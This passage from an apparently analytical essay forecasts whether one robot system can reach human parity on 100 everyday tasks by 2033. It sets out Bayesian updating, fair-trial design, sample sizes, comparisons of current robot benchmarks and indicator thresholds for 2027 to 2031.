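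General models already do best on unpractised tasks, where robot policies are weakest, and the two can work together. But both are weak at precise contact, so combining them improves the odds less than two independent chances of success would. On balance, it seems reasonable to raise the estimate for general parity by the end of 2033 from 25% to about 30%.

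## What evidence would test the forecast?

The forecast is that one robot system will reach the threshold of 100 everyday tasks by the end of 2033. An observation tests it well if the observation is likely when the forecast is right, unlikely when it is wrong, and available early enough to be useful. Bayes' rule shows how far to move. If $p$ is the probability beforehand, and the observation is $R$ times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, then

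$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = R \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The record of earlier forecasts suggested a 20% chance that this one is right, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose that robots have a 60% chance of passing some test in 2029 if the forecast is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. A pass would then be three times as likely if the forecast is right, so it would raise the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

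If no robot passes, $R$ is 40%/80% = 0.5, and the estimate falls to about 11%. The numbers are invented, but anyone who would raise their estimate after a pass has to lower it after a failure. Starting from 30%, a pass would raise the estimate to 56% and a failure would lower it to 18%.

Multiplying the effects of several observations is valid only when the observations are independent. For example, if one company's robot folds shirts well in March and trousers in April, the second result adds little evidence beyond the first.

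### What a fair trial needs

Outsiders have to choose the test tasks and keep them secret until the developer has stopped changing the policy. The RoboEval contest, by contrast, used eight known tasks for two-armed robots and a known scoring formula. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes training a policy directly on that score. The policy won with 0.988, close to full marks. The organisers had tested it on 1,000 unpublished starting conditions per task, but this made almost no difference. Hiding the objects' starting positions is therefore not enough if the developer knows the tasks.

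Tests with hidden arrangements can still expose an inflated score. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS fully completed 45.4% of attempts on the public version of the BEHAVIOR challenge, an annual contest in simulated housework. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that an entry of that name scored 32.0% in the official hidden test. The two versions of the system may have differed, and the entry from He, Ye and colleagues scored about the same on both tests.

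A sensible procedure would be to freeze the robot's policy, draw 100 tasks at random from a much longer list, and have the robot attempt them in buildings it has never been in, with objects bought for the test.

A test of the forecast should time several ordinary adults on the same tasks as the robots, in the same rooms and with the same instructions, and count their mistakes. *RoboDojo* (2026) instead compares policies with expert operators, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice, who control the same robots. A robot could match those operators and still fall short of a person using their own hands, because the operators have to work through the robot's gripper.

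Recordings should be uncut and show every attempt, including failures, because selecting the best results can make a robot look much more reliable than it is. In simulation, the system built by He et al. completed 40.9% of its attempts. The figure rose to 55.2% when they took the best past result for each task, and to 79.5% when they took the best for each starting arrangement. They call these higher figures an optimistic upper bound, but a company that released only its best clips would show viewers the equivalent of the 79.5% figure.

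The log also has to include every reset, hint and pause. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general AI models on the same 391 simulated robot tasks under two sets of rules. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% when it could read the simulator's complete state and restart without limit, but 30% when it had only the robot's sensors and, by default, no resets. On 54 tasks where timing could matter, it solved 23 when the simulation paused while it computed and 17 when the simulation kept running. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the harder tasks, so these percentages are a poor guide to how robots perform in general. But the gaps are large enough that the clock in a trial should never stop while the robot computes.

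Evaluators should log safety separately. If a robot is about to break something, they should stop it, count the attempt as a failure and record what it nearly did. All failures are weighted equally in the threshold, so the log has to show which ones were dangerous.

### How many attempts are enough

If a robot succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ independent attempts, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

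At a 90% success rate, the standard formula for a 95% margin of error gives about 13 percentage points either way for 20 attempts and about 4 points for 200. The formula is crude for 20 attempts, since its range extends to 103%. The Wilson interval is better, and runs from 70% to 97% for 18 successes in 20 attempts and from 85% to 93% for 180 in 200. A robot that succeeds 18 times out of 20 could therefore have a true success rate well below the threshold or well above it.

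The 200 attempts should cover many tasks. Two hundred attempts at folding a towel precisely measure only how well the robot folds towels. Two attempts at each of 100 tasks are also less informative than one attempt at each of 200 tasks. If the robot always succeeds at 90 of the 100 tasks and always fails at the other ten, the second attempts add no information, and the margin of error for everyday tasks in general is about 6 percentage points instead of 4.

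The threshold here is success on 90% of attempts, so 180 successes out of 200 would pass. But a robot whose true success rate is exactly 90% would score at least 180 only a little more than half the time, so a score of 176 on another day shouldn't change anyone's mind much. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, the evaluators would need to see about 188 successes.

The cost of testing is probably not the main obstacle. At ten minutes for each attempt and reset, a trial of 1,000 attempts would take about 170 hours. RoboColosseum, a new test of robots outside the laboratory, promises academic laboratories and partners 10,000 free hours of evaluation, enough for about 60 trials of that size.

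### How the existing tests compare

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing so far to a fair trial. It describes 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Paid evaluators in homes, libraries, food courts, factories and other places made up tasks from whatever objects were around. Two systems then tried each task in turn, from the same starting arrangement. The evaluators didn't know which system was which, and the developers had not trained the systems on the tasks.

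Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking things up or handling cloth, and no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. Robots succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that the evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10.

Training on the specific tasks made a large difference. In a separate part of the test, the policies were first trained on 100 human demonstrations of each task, recorded with the same robot in the same place. The best policy then succeeded 84% of the time on a standard research arm and almost 94% of the time on a two-armed robot, but no policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid. These tasks were different from the ones the evaluators had made up, so the training doesn't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a good part of it.

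The 13% figure may understate what the best robots could do. The test included five robot policies and three general AI models, but not the newest systems from Physical Intelligence, Figure or Generalist AI, and some trials used a low-cost arm. In 901 direct comparisons, the general AI models got further than the robot policy 394 times and less far 265 times, which fits the earlier evidence about Astra. Low scores on unpractised tasks were already part of the case for an estimate as low as 30%, so these results give little reason to change it.

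| Test | What it measures | Best result | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboColosseum | Unpractised tasks at real sites, on four kinds of robot | No more than 13% success in any category, October 2026 | People's results on the same tasks; speed compared with a person |
| RoboArena | Which of two policies does better on one kind of real arm | A ranking of policies, not a level of ability | People's results; walking or driving around; other robots |
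| RoboChallenge | 30 known tasks on real, fixed arms, after training on supplied data | 37.3% success in February 2026, according to Wizwand | Unpractised tasks; unfamiliar places |
| BEHAVIOR challenge | 100 known household tasks in simulated homes | 48.2% of attempts fully completed, November 2026 | Real objects; unpractised tasks; people using their own hands |
| DexBench | Proposed cases from factories, logistics and services | No scores with the June 2026 proposal | Private homes; people's results |

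*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) began with more than 600 comparisons at seven academic institutions. By July 2026 the collection had grown to 3,883 sessions, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). A model from the Chinese start-up Spirit was competing for first place, but *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that it had few trials. Pertsch (2026) confirmed in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had to change their procedures in June after finding evidence of manipulation. Even without manipulation, a ranking on one arm may not hold for another robot. On RoboColosseum's practised tasks, agreement between the rankings on different robots was only 0.24, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

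RoboChallenge gives an absolute success rate, which is more useful here. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sets 30 tasks that developers know in advance, with ten attempts at each. The 37.3% comes from *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects scores. It was more than twice the 17.7% of Physical Intelligence's older π0.5. The videos are public, so other researchers can check or re-grade the attempts, as Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) have done in *PRM-as-a-Judge* with their own measures of progress.

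In the BEHAVIOR challenge, the 2025 winner fully completed 12.4% of its attempts, and the 2026 winner 48.2%. According to He and colleagues, the two contests are not directly comparable, because the second had twice as many tasks, more houses and a tighter time limit. A team that entered both gives a more careful comparison in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), reporting that its Q-score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year. The Q-score gives partial credit for the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves, as BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains.

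The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) gave contestants 20,000 demonstrations, or 1,950 hours, all recorded by people operating the simulated robot. The contest is therefore good evidence that robots can learn long household jobs from demonstrations, at least in simulation, but it provides much less evidence about jobs that nobody has demonstrated.

DexBench, which Ryu and colleagues presented through the World Economic Forum, would be more helpful for finding out why robots fail. It breaks handling work into 18 basic tasks and places each on two scales, one for how hard the object is to perceive and control and one for the kind of dexterity required. If a robot scored well with rigid parts and badly with cloth, developers and buyers would know where the problem is. But if the organisers publish every case, developers will probably train for them, as Larchenko did for RoboEval.

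None of these tests combines hidden tasks, a measured adult standard and a full record of human help. RoboColosseum could come close with little extra work by timing a few adults at each site on the same tasks.

### Could task length measure progress?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has a well-known way of tracking progress in software. It measures how long each task takes a skilled person and then estimates the length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In a simple version, the chance of success $P$ on a task that takes a person time $t$ follows

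$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a robot succeeded at 80% of one-minute tasks and 20% of 16-minute tasks, $\beta$ would be 1 and $h$ would be four minutes. The same robot would reach 90% success only on tasks that take a person 27 seconds or less, so for the threshold used here the 90% length matters much more than the usual 50% one.

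Leet and colleagues used METR's trend-fitting method and found that the average score on six tasks doubled every 53.9 days. Because they tracked scores rather than the length of task a robot could finish, their result doesn't mean that robots could do physical jobs twice as long every two months.

Researchers could apply the full method to the BEHAVIOR tasks, which come with many attempts and a human time for each task, averaging almost six minutes. But these times come from people operating a simulated robot, so researchers would need to time ordinary adults instead.

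A more serious problem is that a physical task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Fastening a necklace takes seconds but is much harder for a robot than sweeping a large hall, which takes an hour. Wang and colleagues found that failures on a given task tended to occur at the same stage, usually the first. If length were the main obstacle, failures would be spread more evenly along the task. In RoboColosseum, robots got only 3.5% of the way through the hardest tasks on average, which also suggests that length is not the main obstacle.

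Task length would therefore be most useful for comparing tasks that require the same kind of skill. Researchers could fit separate curves for rigid objects, cloth and tight insertions, or use DexBench's categories. This would show whether robots can link familiar steps into longer chores. A single figure for all physical work would mostly depend on how many short, difficult tasks and how many long, easy ones were included.

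### What to look for in 2027, 2029 and 2031

The thresholds in the table are this reference's own and apply to the end of each year. A result marked "for" would support general parity by the end of 2033, and one marked "against" would count against it. Results in between should hardly change the estimate. Measurements of transfer and speed should come from a fair trial or something close to one.

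| Indicator | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: success on hidden, unpractised tasks | For: 25% or more. Against: under 15% | For: 50% or more. Against: under 25% | For: 75% or more. Against: under 50% |
| Speed on those tasks, as a share of an adult's | For: 25% or more. Against: under 10% | For: 33% or more. Against: under 15% | For: 40% or more. Against: under 25% |
| Interventions per hour's worth of adult work, on practised chores in new homes | For: 3 or fewer. Against: over 5 | For: 1 or fewer. Against: over 3 | For: 0.5 or fewer. Against: over 1.2 |
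| Touch: taking a named object out of a closed bag | For: 50% with practised objects. Against: too early to say | For: 50% with new objects. Against: under 50% with practised ones | For: 80% with new objects, at half speed. Against: under 50% with new ones |
| Hand lifetime, in grips before a repair | For: 50,000 or more. Against: under 5,000 | For: 300,000 or more. Against: under 20,000 | For: 1.6 million or more. Against: under 50,000 |
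| Data: hours in the largest robot collection | For: 3 million or more. Against: under 1.5 million | For: 30 million or more. Against: under 6 million | For: 250 million or more. Against: under 25 million |

Transfer matters most because it is nearly the same thing as the forecast. The thresholds come from a simple path between RoboColosseum's 13% at the end of 2026 and the required 90% at the end of 2033. On the log-odds scale, which suits a score that can't exceed 100%, a steady rise gives

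$$L(y) = \ln\frac{0.13}{0.87} + \frac{y}{7}\left(\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}-\ln\frac{0.13}{0.87}\right)$$

where $y$ is the number of years after 2026. Converting back gives success rates of 21% in 2027, 46% in 2029 and 74% in 2031, and the table rounds these up. A robot at 25% in 2029 would have to improve about 40% faster than this path to reach 90% in time, and one at 50% in 2031 almost twice as fast. The required pace is not absurd, since the winning BEHAVIOR scores rose more than three times as fast between 2025 and 2026, though on practised tasks.

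The 2027 thresholds are close together, and a single trial may not distinguish 15% from 21%. A result from 2029 would be much more informative. Suppose a success rate of at least 50% by then has a 70% chance if the forecast is right and a 15% chance if it is wrong. Suppose also that a rate below 25% has a 5% chance if the forecast is right and a 55% chance if it is wrong. The high score would then raise a 30% estimate that the forecast is right to about 67%, and the low score would reduce it to about 4%. Someone who thinks progress tends to come in sudden jumps should assign the low score a higher probability if the forecast is right, and would then lower the estimate less.

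Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, even at jobs they have trained for. The 2027 threshold requires speeds in the faster part of that range on unpractised tasks, and later thresholds rise towards half human speed, which the forecast requires. If robots can do the tasks in 2029 but are too slow, that would be weaker evidence against the forecast than if they fail at them, because faster computers and better software can sometimes speed up a robot within weeks.

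A slow robot can need fewer interventions per hour because it does less work, so the table counts interventions for the amount of work an adult does in an hour. If an ordinary chore takes an adult five minutes, an hour's work is 12 chores, and a 90% success rate means 1.2 failures. Figure's robots, which failed 44% of their trials in new homes, would fail about five times. Robots should succeed at well over 90% of practised chores before they reach 90% on unpractised ones, so more than 1.2 interventions in 2031 would be a bad sign for the forecast.

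The touch indicator uses a task instead of counting sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to need a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. A camera can see much less in a closed bag. A robot that does the task with a small camera and a light on its fingertip should still pass, because the forecast concerns what the robot can do. Failure would lower the estimate only a little, since the forecast allows a robot to fail ten of the 100 tasks.

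The thresholds for hand lifetime are the most arbitrary, because no public record of how long robot hands last gives a starting point. A trial of 1,000 attempts with 50 grips each would need 50,000 grips, and a hand that failed sooner in 2031 would be awkward even to test. At the pace of Amazon's warehouse arm, 5,000 grips is about one day's work and 1.6 million is a year's. The higher figures matter mainly for parity in paid work, because an employer pays for every repair, while a developer can repair a hand between test attempts.

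The data thresholds start from the half million hours that Generalist AI reported in April 2026. Tripling every year would produce roughly 3 million, 28 million and 250 million hours by the three dates, and doubling would produce 1.6 million, 6.4 million and 25 million. Data volume is the weakest of the six indicators because it measures an input, and Rintamaki's forecast shows how easily people can mistake growth in inputs for growth in skill. If robots passed the transfer thresholds with little new data, because general AI models had learned to control them well, slow data growth would no longer count against the forecast.

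### Results that would prove little

A humanoid will very likely perform a more spectacular dance or backflip in 2028 than in 2026, whether or not robots are close to general parity with humans. $R$ is therefore close to 1, and such a performance should barely change the estimate.

Sales figures are only slightly better evidence, because a robot can sell well without much skill of its own. If annual sales of a million humanoids were 1.2 times as likely with a correct forecast as with an incorrect one, seeing them would raise an estimate of 30% to 34%. Renewals by households that use their robots without remote help would be stronger evidence, particularly if the owners kept adding new chores.

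A record on a single task mostly shows that somebody collected enough demonstrations of that task. By 2029 a robot may well fold towels faster than any person, but companies can achieve that with or without progress on tasks the robot hasn't practised. It would be more surprising if no robot could match an adult at any common household chore by the end of 2029, after several more years of practice and investment. It would then be hard to believe that one robot would manage 90% of a hundred such chores by 2033.
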